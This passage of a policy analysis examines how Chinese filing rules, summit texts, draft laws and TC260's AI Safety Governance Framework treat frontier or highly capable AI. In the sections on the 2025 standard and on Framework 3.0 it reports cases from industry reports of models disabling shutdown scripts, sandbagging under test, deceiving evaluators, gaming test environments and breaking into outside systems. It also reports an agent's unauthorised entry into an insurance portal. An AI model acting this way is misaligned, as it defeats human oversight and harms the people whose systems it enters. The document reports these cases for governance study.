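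The popular name is misleading about what gets filed. Small models need filing too, and one model can need several filings. Baidu's ERNIE had two algorithm filings by 2024, one for its consumer app and website and another for its products for businesses. In November 2026 Apple Intelligence completed filing for use on Apple's tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai (第一财经), a business news outlet. Apple was adding new types of device to an existing service, and that mattered for the filing whether or not the model had become stronger.

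### The tests

The self-assessment follows TC260's basic safety requirements, first in the 2024 version, TC260-003, and now in the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. According to its introduction, the 2025 version supports filing. Companies whose products are assessed against these requirements helped draft them, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud for both versions and DeepSeek for the second.

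Both texts use the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are types of discrimination. Five are commercial, including disclosure of others' trade secrets and infringement of intellectual property. Seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are badly wrong answers and useless answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

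Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or harmful information, the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, it samples again with the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result, partly by hand and partly with keywords or a classifier (a model that sorts material into categories).

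The finished model goes through three more tests. In the first, the provider draws questions from a bank covering all 31 risks and counts how many answers are free of those risks. The second uses questions the model should refuse, and the third uses questions it should answer.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
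| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions for each method of checking | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

These figures are the same in both versions, except that the 2025 version sets the minimum samples of training data for each type of data separately. A provider that trains on text and images must therefore check at least 4,000 items of each by hand. The provider also keeps a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and updates it weekly. It updates the question banks monthly.

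The test for unnecessary refusals must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. Without this test, a company could pass the others by making its model refuse everything political. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects while avoiding forbidden answers. The output test is also fairly strict in one respect, because it applies to what the model produces before any external filtering.

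A weakness of the assessment is that the provider builds its own question banks and can either run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. A score of 95% on easy questions may therefore mean less than 91% on hard ones. Under the 2024 text, three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report, which gave them a reason to be careful. The tests that officials run through the trial accounts are another check, but outsiders can't tell how much harder those tests are.

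The 2025 standard is a recommended one, and its numbers differ in legal weight. The 90% mark for generated content is a requirement in the main text, but the refusal rates and sample sizes are in an appendix that is only for reference. Under the 2024 text, a provider could even report that it had met only some of the requirements, if it explained why and what it planned to do. In practice, CAC decides what level of compliance is enough.

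### Two clauses that disappeared

TC260-003 required anyone building a service on a third-party foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. Read literally, this rule kept companies from building on a foreign open-weight model unless somebody had filed it. The document also defined 基础模型 ("foundation model") in terms close to Stanford's.

GB/T 45654-2025 contains neither the rule nor the definition. It only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use. The practical effect may be small. If Zhu and Lü are right, a company that offers an unfiled open-source model to the public must now consider a full filing of its own, so the model would still be checked, but the company offering it would do the work.

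The other lost clause is closer to the idea of frontier AI. Under section 4 of TC260-003, providers were to watch for long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They were also to pay particular attention to the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This list closely resembles the dangers that Anderljung and colleagues had used to define frontier AI seven months earlier. A Chinese filing document therefore listed dangerous capabilities, though it did not use the word 前沿 or limit the warning to the strongest models.

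But the warning came with no test. The mandatory assessment covered every clause in sections 5 to 8 but not section 4, where the warning appeared, so providers did not have to report anything about it. The 31 risks do not include self-replication, malware or weapons.

The 2025 standard drops the passage along with the rest of the general provisions. The drafters may have wanted a standard made up of things a provider can check, so the omission does not necessarily mean that Chinese officials lost interest in such risks. The drafters also added some technical requirements. Providers must now look regularly for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. A model that runs on a phone or other device must have a safety module, with keyword lists that update when the device is online.

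### Filings, registrations and enforcement

The number of filed services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to a CAC report covered in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The April 2026 totals below are from Zhu and Lü, and the October totals are from CAC's November notice. The June and August totals are from CAC announcements in two Yicai reports, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

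| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first registration figure was calculated by subtraction, using MLex's report of 330 new registrations during 2025. CAC added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025.

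Registrations have sped up even more. Local offices completed 46 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 224 in September and October. Enforcement probably explains part of the increase. The campaign that began in April, 清朗·整治AI应用乱象 ("Clear and Bright: rectifying disorder in AI applications"), made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase.

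By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, a figure that the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) also reports. They had removed over six million pieces of illegal information as well. The totals cover every kind of violation in that phase, so they don't show how many products lacked a filing. Zhu and Lü describe one company that lacked a filing. It had added a question-and-answer feature to its product through a filed model's API and assumed that the model's filing was enough. Local inspectors told it to complete the missing procedure.

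The totals are a poor guide to the number of Chinese models. They count services, they are cumulative, and CAC publishes successful applications but not stalled ones. They also omit models not offered to the public. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which only about 45% had been filed. Bit Wise points out that research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to release them.

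CAC has begun to label some types of service within the list. Seven of the filings in July and August 2026 were for generative AI on phones, and the September and October batch included one service for humanlike interaction, a type that has had its own rules since July. These labels describe where a model runs and how people relate to it. CAC could presumably add a label for very capable models, but its notices don't have one.

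### Average answers and rare dangers

The filing tests suit the problem they were designed for. If a chatbot has millions of users, the share of bad answers largely determines how much bad content reaches the public. A sample of 1,000 questions measures that share to within about two percentage points. The system also gives officials a list of who offers which service and lets them try each filed service before the public does.

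An average score works badly for rare and severe harms. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for discriminatory remarks, but it would be hard to justify for instructions on making a nerve agent. The test has no separate pass mark for each risk, and the question bank needs only 50 of its 2,000 questions on a risk such as terrorism. A model could answer all 50 unacceptably, lose only about 2.5 percentage points on a representative sample, and still pass.

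A provider could include questions about weapons under national security or "other content prohibited by law", and a careful one may well do so. Those questions would still test only whether the model answers, while the worry about frontier AI is largely about what the model can do. A model that can break into computer networks but refuses when asked gets the same mark as one that cannot. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the refusal, or if the developer's own staff use a version without it. To detect it, a tester would have to remove or bypass the refusals and give the model a real task, such as attacking a practice network. Neither version of the standard requires this, and CAC has not disclosed whether its own testers try it.

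## The frontier term in Chinese-language summit texts, 2023 to 2026

Less than three months after the Interim Measures took effect, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international text about frontier AI issued on 1 November 2023 at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed it, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The declaration uses the word "frontier" eight times.

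*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as the UK government published it, largely repeats the definition by rank in that government's discussion paper. But it also covers specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm, so its definition combines rank with some concern about danger. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

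The declaration creates no legal duties and sets no deadlines or penalties, so China could sign it without amending the Interim Measures. It gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluation and other measures, and it encourages them to be open about their plans. Governments resolve to build their own risk-based policies and accept that these may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

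There seems to be no official Chinese version of the Bletchley Declaration, but private translations exist, such as a bilingual text that a blogger, Cong0ks (2024), posted as *布莱切利宣言 The Bletchley Declaration*. It first renders the key phrase as 人工智能的“前沿” ("the 'frontier' of AI") and then as 前沿人工智能. Those are the obvious choices, but the translation has significant errors elsewhere. In the English, the agreed policies include more transparency from private actors who are developing frontier capabilities. The Chinese has 私人行为者提高透明度，开发前沿人工智能能力 ("private actors increase transparency, develop frontier AI capabilities"), which makes developing frontier AI one of the agreed policies.

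The same translation turns "classifications and categorisations of risk" into 分类和分类, literally "classification and classification". An official translator would probably have used 分类分级, "by category and grade", a stock phrase also used in the Interim Measures. The blog post has no authority, but without an official text, a Chinese reader can't easily tell what the government agreed to.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley Park. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports his message that China would work with Western governments to manage the risks of AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report from the opening day, adds that the delegation wanted stronger control of technological risks, equal weight for development and security, and more say for developing countries. The Xinhua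 report mentions neither frontier AI nor the declaration, although it is in English and could have copied the term. Its early date may explain why the declaration is missing. The delegation was also promoting a Chinese document with its own vocabulary, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier.

### Seoul: Zhipu signs, the government does not

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. It produced two government texts and one set of company promises. Ten countries and the EU signed the first government text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but China did not.

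The second, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, went further than Bletchley on frontier AI. In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the signatories acknowledge a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier models "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They suggest assessing those risks by looking at a model's capabilities, propensities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and reach, among other things. The UK government's summary, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of a severe risk.

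Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the statement. China took part in the ministers' meetings but didn't sign, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent reported.

The day before, Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had been one of 16 companies that agreed to a similar text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a UK government press release, the companies promised that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess risks and when they would consider a severe risk intolerable. More Chinese developers, including MiniMax, joined later. MLex (2025) reported the additions when the British government updated its list of signatories on 7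 February 2025, just before the next summit.

The commitments are voluntary, so neither Britain nor South Korea can penalise Zhipu for breaking them, and no Chinese regulator is a party to them. On paper, they still cover models that China's filing system leaves out, because they apply to the decision to develop a model at all. Zhipu therefore promised foreign governments more about its unreleased models than CAC required under the Measures.

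It is unclear why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and neither MLex nor The Independent gives a reason. The word "frontier" is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, since the declaration China signed at Bletchley the previous November used it eight times. A more likely reason is that the Bletchley declaration left each country to make its own policy, whereas the Seoul ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds. The ministers also presented their statement as a way of carrying out the Seoul Declaration, which China had not signed. Either point could have been enough to keep China from signing, and so could a general preference for working through the United Nations, which appears throughout China's own proposals.

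### Paris and New Delhi

France and India chaired the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. China signed the Paris statement, a non-binding text on inclusive and sustainable AI that the US and Britain declined to join. China's signature showed support for wide access to AI and international cooperation, and had little to do with a special category for the strongest models.

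The Paris summit also showed how a Chinese institution can be labelled "frontier" in English but not in Chinese. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was asked there why China had no AI safety institute like those in Britain and elsewhere. According to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she answered that China had set up a government-supported counterpart, the 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. It was set up as a network so that the many Chinese bodies working on safety could all take part.

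The body's Chinese name literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In English it calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association, which puts safety first. Neither name includes the word "frontier". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment for "China's frontier AI governance". That is a fair description if the body works on severe risks from advanced models, but someone who reads only this English description could easily conclude that the institution has "frontier AI" in its name.

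### The texts China wrote itself

In November 2025 China sent a UN commission the Chinese and English texts of four of its international AI documents. The submission, *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), contains the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, a capacity-building plan of September 2024, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The term 前沿 ("frontier") appears once in the four Chinese texts.

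That single use is in the first point of the Action Plan, which calls on governments, companies and others to 共同探索人工智能技术前沿创新. The Chinese version that Xinhua released on the day has the same wording. The official English, in the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is "jointly explore cutting-edge innovations in AI technology". Here 前沿 describes innovation that China wants more of, as it does in the Beijing and Shanghai industrial plans.

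The official English version of the Action Plan opens by calling AI "a new frontier in human development", but the Chinese term there is 新领域 ("new field"). The 2023 Initiative opens with almost the same sentence in the Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, and its official translation is "a new area". Searching the English Action Plan for "frontier" therefore finds a phrase that doesn't translate 前沿 and misses the one place where 前沿 occurs in the Chinese.

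The four texts also never mention 大模型 (large models) or 生成式人工智能 (generative AI), the terms used in China's domestic rules. Chinese diplomats wrote about 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) as a whole, so they did not need to choose a class of models.

The texts did include several ideas that are elsewhere discussed as frontier AI. The Initiative asks countries to prevent terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals from misusing AI. It proposes testing and assessing AI by level of risk, and managing it by category and grade. It also says that research and development organisations should make sure AI always remains under human control. This last provision applies during development, before any product is open to the public, so the Initiative's requests of developers are broader than those in the Interim Measures.

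The Action Plan adds threat information-sharing, emergency response, and platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety tests. In the passage on open source, China supports the open flow of 非敏感技术资源 ("non-sensitive technical resources"), which implies that some resources are too sensitive to share. The plan doesn't define these sensitive resources. They might include the weights of a model with dangerous skills, but they might equally be ordinary trade or state secrets.

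Concordia AI discussed the Initiative's clauses on terrorism, risk levels and human control under the heading "safety of frontier models". The clauses do address frontier safety concerns, but Concordia supplied the label. The Initiative's risk levels could depend on a model's capabilities, where people use it, or how many people it reaches. The Initiative and the Action Plan are both sets of proposals, and neither binds Chinese developers.

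### What Chinese scientists have signed

Some of China's best-known computer scientists had already used more specific language. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western researchers, who sign statements as individuals. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) describes the first meeting, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened it. The organisers' announcement uses the term "advanced AI", but according to Concordia, the joint statement refers to malicious actors "misusing frontier AI systems".

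The statement called on governments to require registration of models above a certain capability threshold, along with outside audits of their safety and information security. It also called on governments to agree on red lines and to require the shutdown of any system that crossed one. The statement therefore proposed a capability trigger. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, names Yao as a signatory. In the same month, TC260 published its draft safety requirements for filing, mostly about content. Concordia noted at the time that China's existing registration and security reviews did not focus on frontier AI safety.

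Four Chinese scholars, including Yao and Zhang, also co-wrote an article that October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on governments to register frontier systems and test them for dangerous capabilities. Prominent people in Beijing had therefore endorsed the category and a rule based on it before Wu Zhaohui spoke at Bletchley Park, but the Chinese government's own proposals did not include the rule.

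Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. According to IDAIS's summary of its past dialogues, the main result of the 2024 Beijing meeting was a set of red lines for AI development, and the subject of the 2025 Shanghai meeting was misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

The fifth meeting was in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories and says the discussions were about large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks. The Chinese account, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), reports a warning that non-state groups with limited technical ability could obtain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. The warning is about a particular capability and who might gain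 it, regardless of what the model is called.

The Chinese wording of this warning reads like a translation. It uses 有望 ("has hopes of") for the prospect of these groups acquiring such means, but Chinese writers normally keep that phrase for welcome prospects. It probably translates an English "could" or "is likely to". The scientists' statements are thus another route by which English discussions of severe AI risk reach Chinese readers, although universities rather than ministries publish the Chinese accounts.

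### Wuzhen and the US–China dialogue

《前沿人工智能安全与治理2026：风险认知与协同治理》 ("Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Understanding Risks and Governing Together") uses the term in its title. The report was released at the World Internet Conference's 2026 main meeting in Wuzhen, China. The conference is an international organisation in Beijing that grew out of an annual event CAC co-hosted.

An article on Sina Finance, *前沿AI风险跨国扩散，国内监管该怎么跟国际接轨啊？* (2026), describes some of the report's contents, but it carries a notice that AI generated the text, so the details need some caution. According to the article, the report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It finds common weaknesses in incident reporting, emergency response, and cross-border warnings and exercises. It also finds that countries use different evaluation standards and have difficulty sharing data on risks.

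A conference report creates no duties, but this one's title is significant because an organisation with close historical ties to China's internet regulator chose 前沿人工智能 for a text about danger. It was not translating a foreign treaty. The subject is largely foreign in origin, though. A comparison of two dozen countries needs a category that other governments recognise, and "large model filing" would mean little in most of them.

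The US–China agreement of September 2026 did not use such a category, at least as Xinhua reported it. Xinhua's *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026), a review of that month's AI news, says the two governments reached an eight-point consensus. They agreed to set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on 人工智能相关风险和惠益 ("AI-related risks and benefits"), with the next round in November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

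Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel needs a definition of frontier AI. The dialogue can cover any kind of AI, and an incident triggers the channel whatever class of model is involved. The same Xinhua article includes a case that shows why a channel might help. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health insurance portal without authorisation in June, and Australia said that the company did not inform it until September. Officials dealing with such a case would want to know what the agent did and how to stop it before they asked how its model ranked against others. The obligations are modest, however. In Xinhua's account, the two sides promise to talk and to keep a line open, with no mention of a deadline for reporting an incident or of what counts as one.

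### Does the term arrive by translation?

There is no clear sign that 前沿人工智能 entered official Chinese at the Bletchley summit in 2023. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in English, apparently without an official Chinese text, and its delegation talked about AI in general, so the events of 2023 may not support the claim that the term came from translated foreign texts.

Wu Zhaohui's own usage supports the same conclusion. In March 2024, four months after he represented China at a summit on frontier AI, he told a forum in Beijing that the government was continuing to strengthen 前沿性布局, roughly "planning at the frontier" of research, according to a summary from the China Development Research Foundation (2024). He was using 前沿 in the old, approving sense.

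The translation account fits Chinese writing about foreign policy better. In November 2024, a Tsinghua research centre previewed a US-hosted meeting of AI safety institutes. Its brief, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), lists risk assessment and safety testing of 前沿人工智能模型 ("frontier AI models") as the first agenda item. The Chinese phrase is exact, but the brief uses it to describe an agenda set by others.

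| Date | Chinese wording | Where it appears | What 前沿 describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 前沿性布局 | Wu Zhaohui's speech | Research the state supports |
| November 2024 | 前沿人工智能模型 | Tsinghua brief on a US-hosted meeting | A class of models to test |
| July 2025 | 前沿创新 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Innovation to encourage |
| October 2026 | 前沿模型 | Xinhua's monthly review | The strongest models, with their risks |
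| 2026 | 前沿人工智能 | Title of the Wuzhen report | AI that needs safety governance |

The earliest of the counterexamples predates Bletchley. On 29 October 2023, at an event of the Boao Forum for Asia, Concordia AI released a report originally written in Chinese, whose title it gives in English as *Frontier Large Model Risks, Safety and Governance*. The title combined the new adjective, "frontier", with the familiar noun, "large model". The report shows that a Chinese writer could use the category in 2023 without waiting for a summit, although Concordia works closely with the international AI safety community and so probably knew the English term well. Because Concordia is not a government body, the report is little evidence of how officials used the term.

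The Wuzhen report and Xinhua's review are stronger counterexamples because both come from institutions close to the state. By late 2026, the translation account no longer explains every text, though it still works quite well for documents that China's government has signed or drafted. Of these, only the Bletchley Declaration plainly uses "frontier AI" as a category of risk, and British officials led its drafting.

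Xinhua's review shows both habits. The agency uses 前沿模型 in its own voice in the headline of an article about fast-growing abilities and new tests for governance. It also uses 前沿 as praise for the level that Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached in professional work and cyberdefence. Elsewhere it translates the term from a voluntary pledge that American technology executives signed at the end of September, which covers every company that trains or deploys frontier models. The article uses 大模型 for Alibaba's planned new model, which would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

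## Grading by capability in Chinese draft laws and national safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Chinese legal scholars and standards officials have proposed several ways to single out strong or dangerous AI, mostly without using the word 前沿 (frontier). Their proposals usually combine what a system can do with where people use it and how many people it reaches. The scholars wrote complete draft laws, which have no official standing, but legislators can borrow their wording.

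### Three draft laws by scholars

In March 2024, a group led from the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published a draft law that creates a class called 关键人工智能 ("critical AI"). The name echoes 关键信息基础设施 ("critical information infrastructure"), the category in China's Cybersecurity Law for networks whose failure would seriously harm the country.

A system can be classed as critical AI on three main grounds: it runs inside critical infrastructure, such as a power grid; it has a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity; or it is a foundation model that reaches a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Its developers and providers would take on extra safety duties, such as regular risk assessments.

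The third route comes closest to frontier AI, because a model could in principle qualify on size alone, before anyone put it to a sensitive use. But all three criteria measure size or reach, not what the model can do. The draft also sets no figures, so regulators would decide how many models to include.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, preferred licensing. Their Model Law, first published in August 2023 and revised in April 2024, would have a national AI authority draw up a 负面清单 ("negative list"). A company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list, while filing would be enough for everything else. The authority would decide what to list by considering how important a technology is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, stole or misused it.

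The CASS draft also sets separate duties for developers of foundation models, which in the 2023 version include a regular report on social responsibility. These duties depend on a model's place in the supply chain, so they would apply to a modest foundation model as well as a very capable one.

A third group, at Nanjing University Law School, released a draft on 9 April 2026. It has 13 pages, against about 30 for each of the others, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The lead author, Chen Kun, wants a brief "basic law" on principles, with separate statutes on risk, innovation and public-sector uses. Article 26 lists high-risk activities. Most are listed because of their effects or their sector, such as healthcare, finance or the courts. The last item covers activities that may cause systemic risk because they can spread content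 widely or across borders, make decisions automatically, produce synthetic media or mobilise the public.

That item is a kind of capability trigger, but the capabilities mostly concern spreading content and mobilising people, which CAC's older algorithm rules already cover. They do not include skill at hacking or weapons design. A model with those skills would fit better under an earlier item in Article 26, on activities that affect life, safety or major property.

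| Draft | Strictest class short of a ban | What puts a system in it |
|---|---|---|
| CUPL, 2024 | Critical AI | Role in infrastructure, effect on basic rights, or the size and reach of a foundation model |
| CASS, 2023 and 2024 | Negative list | Importance and potential harm, as judged by a national authority |
| Nanjing, 2026 | High-risk activities | Effects, sector, or capabilities such as large-scale dissemination |

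If a developer built a model skilled at hacking and didn't release it, the CUPL draft would class the model as critical AI if it was big enough. The CASS draft would require a permit before development if the authority had listed that kind of system. The CASS approach is the most direct way to regulate a dangerous ability, but it gives officials a lot of discretion, and developers can't calculate what officials will add to the list.

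### The 2024 threshold

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, proposed its own threshold in September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy of the official English text from a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the release to 9 September and describes the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework calls for registering AI systems whose 算力、推理能力达到一定阈值, or "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems used in specific industries. Both groups would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance.

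The Chinese wording is slightly ambiguous. In writing about AI, 推理 can mean reasoning, but it is also the usual word for inference, the running of a trained model. If it means inference here, the clause would concern only hardware. The official English version uses "reasoning", which gives the clause one condition about resources and one about ability. It is unclear whether a system would need to meet both conditions or only one.

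TC260 gave no figure for computing power and no test of reasoning, and CAC's filing and registration procedures still have no such threshold. The clause matters, though, because a system could meet it without being offered to the public. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described the whole framework as covering frontier risks, including help with making weapons and AI escaping human control.

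### From a threshold to a scale

According to SESEC, version 1.0 only introduced the idea of grading AI systems, while version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A threshold determines only which systems must register, while a scale grades every system, so officials can set light requirements for most developers and heavier ones for a few. Capability also counts for less in version 2.0 than in the 2024 clause. Under that clause, strong reasoning could help bring a system onto a register wherever people used it. In version 2.0, the level of intelligence is one of three considerations, and the other two depend on use.

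The new version also extended its advice for developers to cover the whole life cycle. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives an example from the research and development stage, a way to roll back to an earlier version of a model. For systems in operation, the advice includes logging and watermarking.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that the framework is not binding but thinks it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The prediction about standards was good. AI Safety in China reports that a week after the release, TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies, which classify and grade incidents. The committee was also recruiting experts for a national standard on grading AI applications, and it published a draft of that standard the following July.

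### Catastrophic risk in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. CAC guided the work, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre among the contributors. The text is therefore a good guide to the thinking of people close to the regulator.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) credits 基础大模型 with breakthroughs in long-range planning, long-context memory and complex reasoning. That phrase joins the words for "foundation" and "large model", which Chinese writers have treated as near-synonyms since 2021. Neither the preface nor the opening principles use 前沿 ("frontier"). A later box on cyberattacks uses another term, 先进模型 ("advanced models"), and reports that in research and tests such models have repeatedly completed multi-step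 attack simulations on their own and broken through the limits of their test environments.

先进模型 is close in meaning to "frontier models", since a model is advanced only by comparison with others. In the box, though, it refers to the models that showed the behaviour and does not create a class with its own duties.

The framework's statement of principles calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with 灾难性风险 ("catastrophic risks"). The next paragraph calls for timely measures against risks to 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development"). The preface says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is strong language for a cybersecurity committee, but research into norms is a modest response, and none of these passages requires a developer to stop at any point.

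The risk chapter warns that a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. A box gives cases from industry reports. Some models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and some deliberately did worse when they detected a test. Others exploited flaws in a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

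Several of these subjects appeared in TC260's 2024 filing document, in a general clause on deception, self-modification and malware that the committee dropped from the 2025 standard. A voluntary text now covers these subjects in much more detail.

The same chapter describes weaknesses in both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so outsiders can hardly audit them. Users of an open-source model may remove its safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. A grade for one application of an open model may therefore not apply to a modified copy of the model.

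The new version gives most attention to agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks. Its appendix on managing their risks takes up nine pages in Chinese, compared with three for the appendix on grading. In a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at CUPL, said the reason was that large models now do more than answer questions, and that agents' online actions now affect the physical world.

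### How a system gets its grade

Appendix 1 of version 3.0 contains the grading principles. The framework grades risk by 应用场景 (application scenario), 智能化水平 (level of intelligence) and 应用规模 (scale of use), among other dimensions, and matches countermeasures to the grade. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, says the new version puts more emphasis on classification and grading, and on fitting measures to the level of risk.

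TC260's draft standard of 15 July 2026 turns the same idea into a method for developers and operators of AI applications. As China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes it, the method has roughly four steps:

1. Describe the application by its scenario, such as finance or healthcare; its task, such as generating content or controlling something autonomously; and its intelligence, meaning its capability and autonomy.
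2. Look for risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
3. Judge how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be.
4. Give the application the highest and strictest level that applies.

The five levels appear in English as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. They probably translate the same Chinese scale as the levels in version 2.0. The top four resemble the grades that Chinese officials use for accidents and other emergencies (一般, 较大, 重大 and 特别重大), so the scale would be familiar to the people applying it. The draft standard does not treat scale of use as a separate dimension, but it would presumably count towards severity, since a fault in a popular product harms more people.

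Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to look for security flaws in its own network. The agent plans its work and breaks into systems to check whether a flaw is real. Twenty engineers use it, and the public has no access. The scenario is healthcare, the level of intelligence is high and the scale is small. An assessor might reach these results:

| Domain | What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Level |
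|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | The agent goes beyond its permissions and attacks the wrong system | Moderate | High | Major |
| Information | Patient records leak | Moderate | Moderate | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | A test disables equipment that a patient needs | Low | Very high | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Staff rely on the agent and stop checking for themselves | Moderate | Low | General |
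| Ethics | The agent treats some patients unfairly | Very low | Low | Low |

The probabilities and severities are judgements made for this example, and another assessor might rate them a level higher or lower. The overall level is major, the fourth of five, because the most severe result sets it. An average would have obscured the two serious risks by combining them with the milder ones, much as the single pass mark for generated content does in CAC's filing tests. Under version 3.0, the hospital group would then choose measures suited to a major risk, perhaps requiring a human to approve each break-in.

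The agent would not need to be filed under the Interim Measures, because it does not serve the public. It might still receive a higher grade under this method than a chatbot with many users, so grading can direct attention to systems that the filing requirement does not cover.

Capability affects the result. If the engineers used a weaker tool that could only list known flaws, not act on them, the risks to cyber systems and patients would fall sharply. But the method accounts for capability only as part of an application. If a developer kept the stronger model in its laboratory with no assigned use, there would be no scenario or task to describe. The draft standard covers developers of applications, and it is doubtful whether a model alone counts as an application.

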